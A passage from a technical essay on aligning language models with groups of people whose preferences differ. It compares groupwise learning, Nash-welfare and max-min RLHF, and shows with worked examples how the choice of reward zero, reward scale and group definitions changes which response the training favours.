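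Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference model produces. They analyze a version of RLHF that clips extreme fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative case, the distortion grows like $\kappa B$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $B$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. When the distributions match, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, the same rate as the best possible method.

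In a summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers, Oko and colleagues describe the resulting model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, because a distortion proportional to $\kappa$ still allows a large loss when $\kappa$ is large, and the theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality. The theorem does weaken the claim that varied preferences alone make standard training fail badly on average, but it does not show how any particular group fares.

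### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues extend the distortion guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list, which the developer fixes in advance and which may include overlapping groups. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, needs one comparison from each user. It keeps a lottery over responses for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Take a new user and mix the lotteries of the groups to which that user belongs.
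2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
3. In the lottery of each of the user's groups, raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one.
4. Increase a group's weight in later mixtures if its own lottery would have done better than the mixture, and reduce it if the lottery would have done worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. Like the policy in group-robust DPO, it is group-conditioned, so it needs the user's groups as input when it answers.

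Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no single lottery beats this policy by more than a small margin in any group's average comparisons. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of users from the group. The straight-line argument then applies within each group, so each group's distortion bound approaches the same limit, 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$. Each group's benchmark is the best single lottery for that group, so two groups can both have a distortion of 1 while one fares much worse than the other.

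The bound improves when a group's members want similar things. Suppose members would average 0.90 if each received their favorite response, and the best single lottery for the group gives them 0.85. At $\kappa = 4$, the guarantee with unlimited data is then about 0.80, so the distortion is at most 1.07 instead of 2.07. If all members share a favorite response and the policy is allowed to always give it, the bound approaches 1.

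Conditioning the policy on the user's group can even reduce distortion below 1. In the coin-flip population, such a policy can give minority members the special response and everyone else another one. The average utility is then 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the best single response.

The proof requires far more data than most developers could collect from a small group. One of the groups in the experiment described next has about 435 members in each training set. For a group of that size and 95% confidence, the formula bounds the margin at about 2.5, which guarantees nothing because the margin cannot exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 users from that group. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of how the method performs at realistic group sizes.

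### Coffee drinkers and simulated readers

The first experiment used data from a public coffee tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues kept the 3,744 people who rated all four, set 375 aside to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for analysis. They converted each rating to a utility between 0 and 1 and generated one comparison per person from the ratings. The method used the comparisons and the group memberships but not the ratings. The researchers kept the ratings to measure how well the learned policy served people outside the training set. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home.

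The second experiment used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined separate ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and analyzed 1,497 of them.

The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group. In both experiments, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, with ties broken at random.

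| Method | Coffee | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group gets roughly 78% of the utility that its best single lottery would give it, and 1.08 means roughly 93%. The third row uses the same algorithm without the group labels, so most of the gain comes from the labels. In the coffee experiment, the groupwise method also did slightly better than Nash learning for the population as a whole, with a distortion of 0.99 compared with 1.01.

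The coffee column also shows that training on the whole population can hurt a group. Handing out coffees at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one lottery for everyone. When Brodkey and colleagues let Nash learning move further from random, the population's average improved, but older people, women and people with little expertise did worse. The groupwise method beat random coffees by only about 0.04.

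With choices at $\kappa = 4$, the groupwise method's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, far below the worst-case bound of 2.07. Nash learning's was 1.27 and 1.32. These populations were evidently much easier than the coin-flip example.

The results are good evidence that knowing a user's groups helps when the groups' preferences differ. Brodkey and colleagues chose several groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, which favors a method that uses group labels. They did not compare the method with MaxMin-RLHF or group-robust DPO, so the experiments do not show whether it makes the best use of the labels.

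The coffee experiment gives much better evidence about well-being than the other experiment. A coffee rating comes close to satisfying the premises because the person rating the coffee also drinks it, and most of its effect on them is the taste. The rating is still only a proxy for utility, and Brodkey and colleagues assume that one step on the scale is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating means zero utility. In the other experiment, the ratings are a language model's predictions of what certain kinds of readers would say. Nobody read the answers, so no reader learned anything from them.

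### A product of two scores

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "welfare" only as a name for a weighted sum of scores. It trains a three-billion-parameter model to maximize the geometric mean of a "user welfare" and an "LLM welfare", which is the Nash-welfare objective with the user and the model in place of two groups of people.

| Component | Weight for the user | Weight for the model |
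| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length within a target range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning before the answer | 0.3 | none |
| Reasoning in the required format | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the model's payoff table | none | 0.2 |

Before answering, the model fills in a payoff table with estimates of how much each combination of user and model behavior would benefit each side, then picks the combination for which the product of the two estimates is highest. For most tasks, another language model scores the quality of the answer.

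The weights matter to how these results are read. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, training on the user's score alone gave the user 0.75 and the model 0.44, while training on the product gave the user 0.62 and the model 0.82. The product rose partly because nearly every response now followed the required format, which does little for the person reading it. The user's score fell even though the judge rated the quality of the answers higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.73, so the drop must come from length and reasoning time. A user who cares mainly about quality would be better off with the second model, and one who hates waiting might be better off with the first. Zhu and colleagues varied each weight by 0.1 and found fairly stable performance, but they measured it with the same kinds of scores.

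Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for the paper's model, 3.73 for one trained to imitate good answers and 3.46 for the original. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the product score, which is some evidence that the formula reflects what people like. But the raters did not see answers from the model trained on the user's score alone, so the study can't establish whether including the model's "welfare" helped or hurt users. The ratings also measured satisfaction with answers to test questions, which the raters had not asked for their own purposes.

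### What anyone measured

None of these training studies followed group members to find out whether they fared better. MaxMin-RLHF relied on GPT-4's judgments, and the Nash-welfare paper relied on simulated rewards. Bakker and colleagues collected thousands of real ratings, but participants were rating statements they read once during the experiment. The coffee ratings come closest to direct reports of how people experienced an outcome, but they did not involve language models.

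The advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows that better evidence is possible. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes another suitable design, a seven-week randomized trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants logged their meals daily and completed a standard emotions questionnaire weekly, and the researchers compared the changes between the first and last weeks. Neither trial compared ways of combining group rewards, but researchers could randomly assign people to a policy trained on pooled data or a max-min policy and ask the same questions.

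Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the max-min policy improves one group's well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but worthwhile effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,570 members of that group for each policy, or 3,140 in all. If the group is 10% of the population and the researchers recruit at random, they would need more than 31,000 participants, compared with 2,302 in the advice trial. Recruiting directly from the group would reduce the number to about 3,140, but the researchers would have to know in advance which group the method is supposed to help.

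## How the zero and the scale of each group's reward decide what is compared

A trial like that would measure every group on the same questionnaire, but group rewards have no such common measure. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero of each group's reward, and they determine its scale only under an assumption. Yet max-min and Nash-welfare training both depend on how a reward of 0.5 for group 1 compares with a reward of 0.5 for group 2.

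### Same choices, different winners

In the A, B, C example, group 1's rewards are 1, 1/2 and 0, and group 2's are 0, 1/2 and 1. Adding 1 to each of group 2's rewards changes no predicted choice, so we couldn't distinguish the original rewards from the shifted ones with any amount of comparison data.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Group 2, with 1 added | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
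| Minimum | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |

Both rules now select A, group 2's worst response, even when lotteries are allowed. Group 2's value is now 2 minus group 1's value, so the minimum and the product are both highest when group 1's value is as high as possible.

Doubling group 2's original rewards, to 0, 1 and 2, does change the predictions: group 2 should now pick C over A 88% of the time instead of 73%. But group 2's choices could be more lopsided either because its members have more at stake or because they have the same stakes and choose more consistently. Reading the larger rewards as larger stakes assumes that all groups are equally consistent, as Gölz and colleagues do when they give every user the same $\kappa$. In *DARC*, a method for choosing among candidate responses when people disagree, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe learned reward models as often identifiable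 only up to an affine transformation, which leaves both the zero and the scale open.

Doubling group 2's reward changes which policy is best under the minimum and the average, but not under the product. If a policy gives group 1 a share $s$ of the range between its worst and best responses, it gives group 2 a share $1-s$ of its own range, and the two values are $s$ and $2(1-s)$. The minimum is highest at $s = 2/3$, which gives group 1 two thirds of its range and group 2 one third. The product is highest at $s = 1/2$, as it was before the doubling. The average is highest at $s = 0$, where the policy always answers C.

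Under the max-min objective, a group can therefore do better when its annotators choose less consistently. If group 2's annotators clicked at random on half of their comparisons, they would pick C over A only 62% of the time, and the fitted gap between them would shrink from 1 to about 0.47. Group 2 would then get 68% of its range under the max-min policy.

### What each rule needs to know

Economists worked out between 1970 and 1980 which changes of zero and scale leave a rule's choices unaffected. The main results are due to Amartya Sen, to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and to Kevin Roberts. For the three rules here, they come to this:

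| Rule | Harmless changes of zero | Harmless changes of scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or average | Any constant, different for each group | The same factor for every group |
| Minimum | The same constant for every group | The same factor for every group |
| Product | None | Any positive factor, different for each group |

Adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the sum by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive factor multiplies the product by that factor under every policy, which also preserves the ranking. The minimum depends on which group is lower, so its ranking is sure to stay the same only if every group's rewards change in the same way. If training also penalizes leaving the reference model, even scaling all groups' rewards equally can change the result, since doubling them has the same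 effect on max-min training as halving $\beta$.

Preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups. These constants don't affect which policy maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards. Researchers proposed max-min and Nash-welfare training because the sum neglects minorities, but the results of both methods depend on the constants, which must therefore come from a source other than the comparisons.

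Someone therefore has to choose a normalization. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen proved in 1970 that the same conditions still conflict when each person's utility is known except for its own zero and scale, so any normalization has to give up at least one of them. Normalizations usually give up the condition that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people feel about those two, because they measure the two options against some third one.

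### The constant in the Nash-welfare method

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues measured each group's reward from its worst response to the prompt, and suggested the reward under a reference policy as an alternative zero. Both choices follow John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the zero is the least that a party would accept. If the zero is a group's reward for some outcome, adding a constant to all of that group's rewards shifts the zero equally and changes nothing. Each group can also have its own scale, because multiplying one group's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the product.

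The 2026 version instead adds a single constant $C_0$ to every group's rewards to keep them all positive. Zhong and colleagues note that the constant cancels from every comparison, but that different constants may lead to different policies and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

Using a single constant for all groups is not neutral. In their model, a group's reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, plus $C_0$. Suppose one feature describes the three responses, and group 1 gives it a weight of 1 and group 2 a weight of −1. The table shows three ways to code the feature, all with $C_0 = 1.5$.

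| Feature of A, B, C | Group 1's rewards | Group 2's rewards | Highest product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | C |
| 1/2, 0, −1/2 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 | B |
| 0, −1/2, −1 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | A |

All three codings predict the same choices, but Nash welfare selects a different response under each, and max-min makes the same three selections. When the features come from inside a language model, nobody has chosen their zero with fairness in mind.

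The constant also weakens the guarantee that, with two groups, the Nash solution gives each group at least half of its maximum reward. In the first row, C is group 1's least favored response, yet it gives the group a reward of 1.5 out of a possible 2.5, or 60% of its maximum.

A large constant turns the product rule into the average rule. To see this, write the geometric mean as

$$\Big(\prod_{g=1}^{M}(C_0+V_g)\Big)^{1/M} = C_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\ln\big(1+V_g/C_0\big)\Big)$$

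where $V_g$ is group $g$'s value before the constant. When $C_0$ is much larger than the values, $\ln(1+z)$ is close to $z - z^2/2$, and the expression becomes approximately

$$C_0 + \bar V - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{2C_0}$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average of the group values and $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is their variance. The first term is the same for every policy. The last term penalizes inequality, but it shrinks toward zero as the constant grows, which leaves only the average.

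The constant doesn't have to be large. In the earlier example, response D gives the two groups 0.3 and 0.9, and response F gives them 0.6 and 0.2. With no constant, the Nash-welfare policy answers D 86% of the time. Adding 0.15 to both groups' rewards is enough to make it answer D every time, as the average rule does. If these were the rewards before adding a constant, the 2026 method would require a constant above 0.9.

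### Raw rewards in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step in their paper or its appendices that gives the groups' rewards a common zero or scale. Their algorithm compares the fitted rewards directly, although a reward model's overall level depends on arbitrary factors such as its initial weights. If one group's scores were far above the other's, the algorithm could spend the whole run optimizing for the lower-scoring group. Win rates rose for both groups in their experiments, so the offsets did no obvious harm there, but the method has no safeguard against such harm.

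The lower bound in their theory concerns the "alignment gap", a group's shortfall from the policy trained for it alone. Any constant added to a group's reward cancels from this difference. So the paper measures the harm of pooling by the alignment gap but trains on a different quantity. MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, is closer to the theory, because the divergence it minimizes is the largest alignment gap divided by $\beta$.

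### Gains over the worst response or the reference model

The alignment gap is one of several quantities that do not depend on the free constant. The table shows the max-min rule applied to six quantities, in the version of the example where group 2's rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and there is no penalty for diverging from it.

| Quantity compared | Group 1's share of its range | Group 2's share of its range |
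| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over the group's worst response | 67% | 33% |
| Gain over the reference model | 85% | 15% |
| Standard deviations above the reference model's average | 85% | 15% |
| Regret, the shortfall from the group's best | 33% | 67% |
| Share of the way from worst to best | 50% | 50% |
| Rank among all possible policies | 50% | 50% |

The rewards and the rule are the same in every row, so a developer who promises to help the worst-off group could keep that promise while giving group 2 anything from 15% to 67% of its range.

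Measuring from the worst response is easy when the list of responses is short, and it keeps the gains from being negative, as the product requires. But the result depends on responses that nobody would give. If we add to the original rewards a fourth response, an insult aimed at group 2, worth −1 to group 2 and 0 to group 1, then group 2's rewards for A, B and C, measured from this new low point, become 1, 3/2 and 2. These are the shifted rewards from the start of the section, so both rules select A, the worst of the three original responses for group 2. A language model can produce almost any text, so its worst response is whatever text the reward model scores lowest, and that score is likely to be unreliable.

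Gain over the reference model has a plainer meaning: it measures how much a group has gained or lost from preference training. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding a constant to the reward does not change this difference, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. However, the measure preserves any advantage a group has in the reference model. In the example, group 1 already gets 85% of its range under the reference model, and every change that helps one group hurts the other. The highest minimum gain is therefore zero, and max-min training leaves both groups' values unchanged. Another baseline, such as the human-written answers that Ouyang and colleagues used as their zero, would avoid this only if it were fair to both groups.

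### Regret and demanding tastes

Regret is the most that a group could get from any policy, minus what it gets:

$$\text{Regret}_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_g(\pi') - V_g(\pi)$$

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis propose minimizing the largest regret across types of annotators when nobody has recorded who belongs to which type. This applies the idea behind excess loss to group values. The types must first be inferred from the annotators' choices. According to An and Du, the three researchers also argue that comparisons of two responses may not contain enough information to separate the types, which is a reason to collect richer feedback, such as choices among three responses.

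The main argument for regret is that some groups have low rewards whatever the model does. Suppose one group's rewards lie between 0.1 and 0.3, another's lie between 0.5 and 1, and the two groups want opposite things. Max-min training on raw rewards gives the first group everything it wants, although that group can gain at most 0.2 and the second can lose 0.5. Minimizing the largest regret gives the first group 29% of its range and the second group 71% of its own.

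Regret can be harder to compute when the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies recommendations for a person whose utility is only partly known, and finds that a simplification that works for the max-min objective fails for min-max regret. The same difficulty could arise for a method that guards against errors in the fitted rewards, as the pessimistic Nash-welfare method does, because each group's best attainable value changes with its estimated reward.

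Any comparison with a group's own best is open to a moral objection. Under the original rewards, every rule in the table gave each group a value of 0.5. Suppose group 2 then discovers a taste for a very elaborate answer, G, worth 2 to group 2 and nothing to group 1.

| Quantity compared | Group 1's value afterward | Group 2's value afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over the worst response | 0.67 | 0.67 |
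| Share of the way from worst to best | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Regret | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Under min-max regret, group 1 ends up worse off because group 2 has found something it likes more. Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes, a term associated with Ronald Dworkin. It is unclear why people content with plain answers should give way to people who have cultivated a liking for elaborate ones.

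The answer depends on where the 2 comes from. If group 2 consists of patients who can follow their treatment only with the elaborate answer, its larger claim seems to reflect a need, and comparing gains from the worst response would give the group too little. Comparisons of responses do not show whether a strong preference is a need or a taste, so someone has to judge that from other evidence. Regret is easier to defend when that judgment is possible.

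In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a compromise for bargaining problems that measures how far each group gets from its worst outcome to its best. This puts every group on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing the zero or scale of a group's reward has no effect. It also keeps group 1 from losing when group 2 discovers G, although group 2 still gets the whole gain.

Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes trivial preferences count as much as serious ones. Suppose that sighted readers prefer answers with tables by 0.1, while people who use screen readers find tables nearly unusable and prefer answers without them by 3. After rescaling, both gaps become 1, and the max-min rule uses tables half of the time. That result is hard to justify if the fitted rewards measure intensity at all, but much more reasonable if they mostly reflect how carefully each group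 clicked.

### Standard deviations and ranks

Engineers often rescale rewards to stop one of them from dominating training. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a medical model on separate rewards for qualities such as correctness, usefulness and format, which they put on one scale using statistics that stay fixed during training. These rewards represent objectives rather than groups, but a developer could rescale group rewards the same way, for instance by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation over the reference model's responses.

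Dividing each group's reward by its standard deviation keeps training stable, but it makes a group's influence depend on what the reference model produces. Suppose group 1 loses 1 from a response the reference model gives half of the time, and group 2 loses 1 from a response it gives 1% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the same loss counts as 2 standard deviations for group 1 and about 10 for group 2, only because the response group 2 dislikes is rarer.

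*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces rewards with a kind of ranking that has no units, because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest sum even though that person's favorite policy stays the same. Each policy is a point in a geometric space of all possible policies, and its rank for a person is the fraction of the space's volume that the person likes no better. A policy at the 70th percentile for someone is at least as good to that person as 70% of all policies.

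Alamdari and colleagues' "max-quantile" rule makes the lowest percentile as high as possible. They prove that some policy always reaches at least the 36th percentile for everybody, however many people there are and however much they disagree. This guarantee is modest, because with a single prompt, a policy that gives every possible response equally often already meets it. The rule is useful because it searches for a better policy.

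The researchers tested the rules in a simulation where one inspector monitors five warehouses and each simulated person cares about one of them. They multiplied each person's penalty for incidents by a random factor, which could make one person's penalties up to 20 times another's. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone fares equally well, and the geometric mean, which is higher when people fare better and more equally.

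| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Sum of percentiles (Borda) | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Maximizing the sum almost ignored one person, and even maximizing the minimum gave unequal results. But both measures use returns rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person, so the evaluation assumes that differences in scale are meaningless. That assumption is right when the scale factors are random. If one person suffered 20 times as much from an incident, though, a proper response to it would be counted as unfair. The comparison also omits maximizing the product, which would have been a good alternative to test because it does not depend on scale.

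It is harder to choose the set of alternatives for ranking a language model's responses. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, so any sensible policy would rank near the top for everyone if the set included them all. A developer could instead rank a response by the share of the reference model's responses that a group likes less. But if the group's members agree and choose consistently, this share is the response's win rate against the reference model. Comparing rewards then becomes a comparison of agreement again, with no information about how much anyone cares.

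### Floors instead of a lowest value

A developer can also guarantee a group some minimum and then do as well as possible for everyone else. Latham and Moharrami study the case of one target population and one protected group. Their method maximizes the target population's reward, less the usual penalty, while keeping the protected group's value at or above a floor. The best policy has the familiar closed form with a combined reward:

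$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,(r_1(x,y)+\lambda r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the protected group's reward $r_2$ is zero if the group's value is above the floor without it. Otherwise, the method raises $\lambda$ until the value reaches the floor. A conservative version leaves a margin for errors in the fitted rewards. The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so the group can still do badly on particular ones.

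The max-min objective can sacrifice large gains for everyone else to give the worst-off group slightly more. A floor has the advantage that a group stops getting priority once it reaches the floor. But a fixed floor needs a meaningful zero. In the original example, with a negligible penalty, maximizing group 1's reward while keeping group 2 at 0.3 or above gives group 1 a value of 0.7. Adding 1 to group 2's rewards makes every policy satisfy the floor, so the chosen policy always answers A. Latham and Moharrami state this problem and note that a floor on the gain over the reference model avoids it. Unlike a fixed floor, it only keeps a group from doing worse than under the reference model, and does nothing for a group that the reference model already served badly.

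Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, choose a zero that does not depend on any trained model. They consider a model that has to pick one of two responses, and measure each person's welfare against a coin flip:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_n(x,y)-r_n(x,y')\big)\big(P(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

$P(y)$ is the chance that the model picks $y$ over $y'$. If a person's reward gap is 2 and the model picks the better response 75% of the time, that person's welfare is 0.5. At 25% it is −0.5. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards doesn't change their welfare, because the formula uses only the gap. Zero welfare is halfway between a person's best and worst outcomes, because reversing all of the model's choices turns the best outcome into the worst.

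The method then maximizes total welfare subject to a floor for every person or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss several floors:

- A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under coin flips. Some policy can always meet it, because coin flips do.
- A floor at a small negative share of each person's maximum lets everyone lose a little, in proportion to what they could have gained.
- A floor at the max-min value keeps the worst-off person as well off as possible and uses any remaining freedom to help the others.

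Each floor adds weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. A floor at the max-min value depends on how each person's welfare is scaled, because it compares one person's welfare with another's. Rescaling someone's welfare does not change whether they fall below zero or below a given share of their own maximum.

A test of this approach used the recorded choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses. Maximizing the sum, ordinary pooled training, and following a randomly drawn annotator's preference on each question all left some people worse off than coin flips would. With the floors in place, nobody fell below the chosen level. Average welfare dropped as the floors tightened, and most of the drop came from a small number of annotators whose floors were hard to meet. These results show the trade-off among preferences fitted to 15 features of the text, not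 the experience of people using a trained model.

The question of demanding tastes arises again with the few annotators whose floors most reduce everyone else's rewards. They may have unusual needs or unusual opinions, or the 15 features may describe their clicks badly. A floor of zero protects them in all three cases, and everyone else loses the same amount in each. Once the floors are met, the method still maximizes a sum, so people with larger fitted rewards have more influence on the result. A developer who doubts that these rewards measure how much is at stake for each person would have to rescale them first.

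## How the definition of groups decides who counts as worst off

Even with an agreed zero and scale, a group's reward is an average over its members. A rule that protects the worst-off group can therefore fail to protect the worst-off person, and who it helps depends on how the developer draws the groups.

Suppose a population has four equal subgroups: young northerners, old northerners, young southerners and old southerners. The model can give either of two responses.

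| | Young, north | Old, north | Young, south | Old, south |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The developer can group these people by age, by region or by both. The last column below shows how often the Nash-welfare policy answers X when it is allowed to mix the two responses. The max-min policy does not mix them under any of the three groupings.

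| Groups | Lowest value under X | Lowest value under Y | Max-min choice | Nash-welfare share of X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young and old | 0.5 | 0.2 | X | 100% |
| North and south | 0 | 0.4 | Y | 17% |
| All four subgroups | 0 | 0.2 | Y | 24% |

When the groups are defined by age, choosing X over Y raises the value of the worse-off group, the old, from 0.2 to 0.5. Only old northerners gain, going from 0.2 to 1, while old southerners fall from 0.2 to 0. The developer could still truthfully say that the worst-off age group's value had more than doubled.

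The average over all people is 0.5 under X and 0.4 under Y, however the developer groups them, but the results of max-min and Nash-welfare training can change with the grouping. For a fixed policy, splitting groups more finely can lower the lowest group average but never raise it, because at least one part of any group has an average no higher than the whole group's. A developer who uses broad groups will therefore tend to report a higher minimum for the same policy.

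The finest division puts each person in a separate group. Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on a social choice principle that they describe as maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals, but their formula takes the minimum over subpopulations. The two are equivalent only if everyone in a subpopulation fares equally well.

### Groups that overlap

Everyone in the example belongs to both an age group and a region, so a developer might try to protect all four broad groups at once. This works here because the southerners' value of 0 under X rules X out. But it can fail completely when the harm falls on people with a particular combination of traits.

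Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe such a failure. In a population divided evenly by race and gender, a classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. It therefore accepts half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people, so checking race and gender separately reveals no disparity.

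The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose old northerners and young southerners want formal answers, while young northerners and old southerners want casual ones, and everyone values the preferred style at 1 and the other at 0. Suppose also that the old, the young, the northerners and the southerners are each split evenly between the two styles. Each of these groups then has a value of 0.5 under every policy that treats users alike. The minimum and the product are the same under all these policies, so a model that always answers formally counts as optimal. If the groups are instead the four combinations of age and region, both rules choose each style half of the time.

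Kearns and colleagues point out that protecting every possible subgroup is not an option, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Similarly, the people who dislike a language model's answers form a badly served group, whatever the model does. Kearns and colleagues therefore propose protecting a large but structured collection of groups, such as every group that a simple rule on the protected traits can define. This excludes groups that someone could define only after seeing the results.

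Kearns and colleagues prove that even checking such a collection for an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally as hard as a standard learning problem with no efficient solution in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning methods often do well on that problem, so they can also search for badly treated subgroups. The team used simple regression for this search on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected traits. The resulting classifiers had approximately equal false-positive rates across those groups and still made useful predictions.

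The goal of multigroup learning is a single predictor that does about as well on each of many overlapping groups as that group's own best predictor. Brodkey and colleagues apply this idea to language models in their method, groupwise learning from human feedback. Training a separate model for every combination of group memberships would be simpler, but $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations. Ten groups can produce up to 1,024, which would leave about three people per combination in a sample the size of the coffee experiment's.

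Their method avoids this fragmentation by using each comparison for every group the user belongs to. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles when the smallest group's share of the population halves. The guarantee covers only the groups on the developer's list. In the example of formal and casual answers, a policy that always answers formally gives the old, the young, northerners and southerners each as much as any single lottery could, so it satisfies the guarantee for all four. The developer would have to add old southerners to the list to protect them.

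### Named groups and discovered clusters

The groups in the Nash-welfare method are called parties, and someone outside the method chooses them, sets their weights and decides which preferences are admissible. A party could be a country, a demographic group or a set of stakeholders such as patients or nurses. Zhong and colleagues assume that the data show which party made each comparison, and they write that party membership "carries normative meaning" when the method combines the rewards.

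MaxMin-RLHF has no such labels, so a group is the set of people whose choices one reward model predicts better than the others do. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with differences in race, ethnicity, age and gender, but the clustering uses none of these traits. By "minority" they mean a set of people who make unusual choices and supply few of the comparisons. Members of an ethnic minority who disagree with one another may end up in different clusters, each made up mostly of people outside that minority.

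The designer also has to choose the number of clusters. In the Tulu2-7B experiment, two was right because the simulated annotators came from two groups. With real people, nobody knows the right number, and the wrong choice can hide a minority.

Max-min training may not protect a small group if the designer asks for too few clusters. Suppose 60% of people want short answers, 30% want detailed ones and 10% want answers in simple language. Everyone values their favorite kind at 1 and the other two at 0. If the designer asks for two clusters, the best fit puts the 60% in one and everyone else in the other. The second cluster's reward model then scores detailed answers at 0.72, simple ones at 0.24 and short ones at 0. A policy trained with max-min on the two reward models gives short answers 42% of the time and detailed ones 58% of the time. It never answers in simple language, because the second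 cluster's model scores detailed answers higher. If the designer asks for three clusters, the 10% get their own, and the policy gives each kind of answer a third of the time.

The clusters also depend on which prompts the annotators saw. In the example with responses X and Y, northerners prefer X and southerners prefer Y, so clustering on that choice would group annotators by region, and max-min training would select Y. But if most of the comparisons came from prompts that divide the young from the old, clustering would group them by age, and max-min training would select X.

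Accurate predictions do not show that a cluster is a real community or that its members share lasting values, as Wu and Bodhwani warn. They suggest several checks:

- whether the same clusters appear when researchers resample the data
- whether the clusters predict answers to new questions
- whether they predict better than simple descriptors or a few of the person's earlier answers

They also recommend asking people whether a label such as "values tradition" describes them before attaching it to a cluster.

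Clustering has one advantage over named groups: it can find a minority that no demographic form records, such as the people in the example who want simple language. A developer can therefore claim that MaxMin-RLHF protects minorities defined by shared preferences, if the clustering finds them. To claim that it protects a social minority, the developer would have to measure how that minority fares under the finished policy.

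### Small groups and split groups

The minimum does not depend on a group's size. If group 2 in the A, B, C example were one person in a thousand, the max-min policy would still give each group a value of 0.5, although always answering A would give 999 people their favorite response. This protects small minorities, but it also lets a few people with unusual tastes determine half of the answers everyone receives. Whether that is fair depends on how much is at stake for them.

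If a developer splits group 2 into two halves with identical preferences, the minimum also stays the same under every policy. A split changes the result only when the two halves fare differently, as the old did in the north and south.

An equally weighted product behaves differently. Suppose the policy answers A with probability $s$ and C otherwise, so that the two groups have values $s$ and $1-s$. If group 2 appears as $k$ identical groups, the product is

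$$s\,(1-s)^k$$

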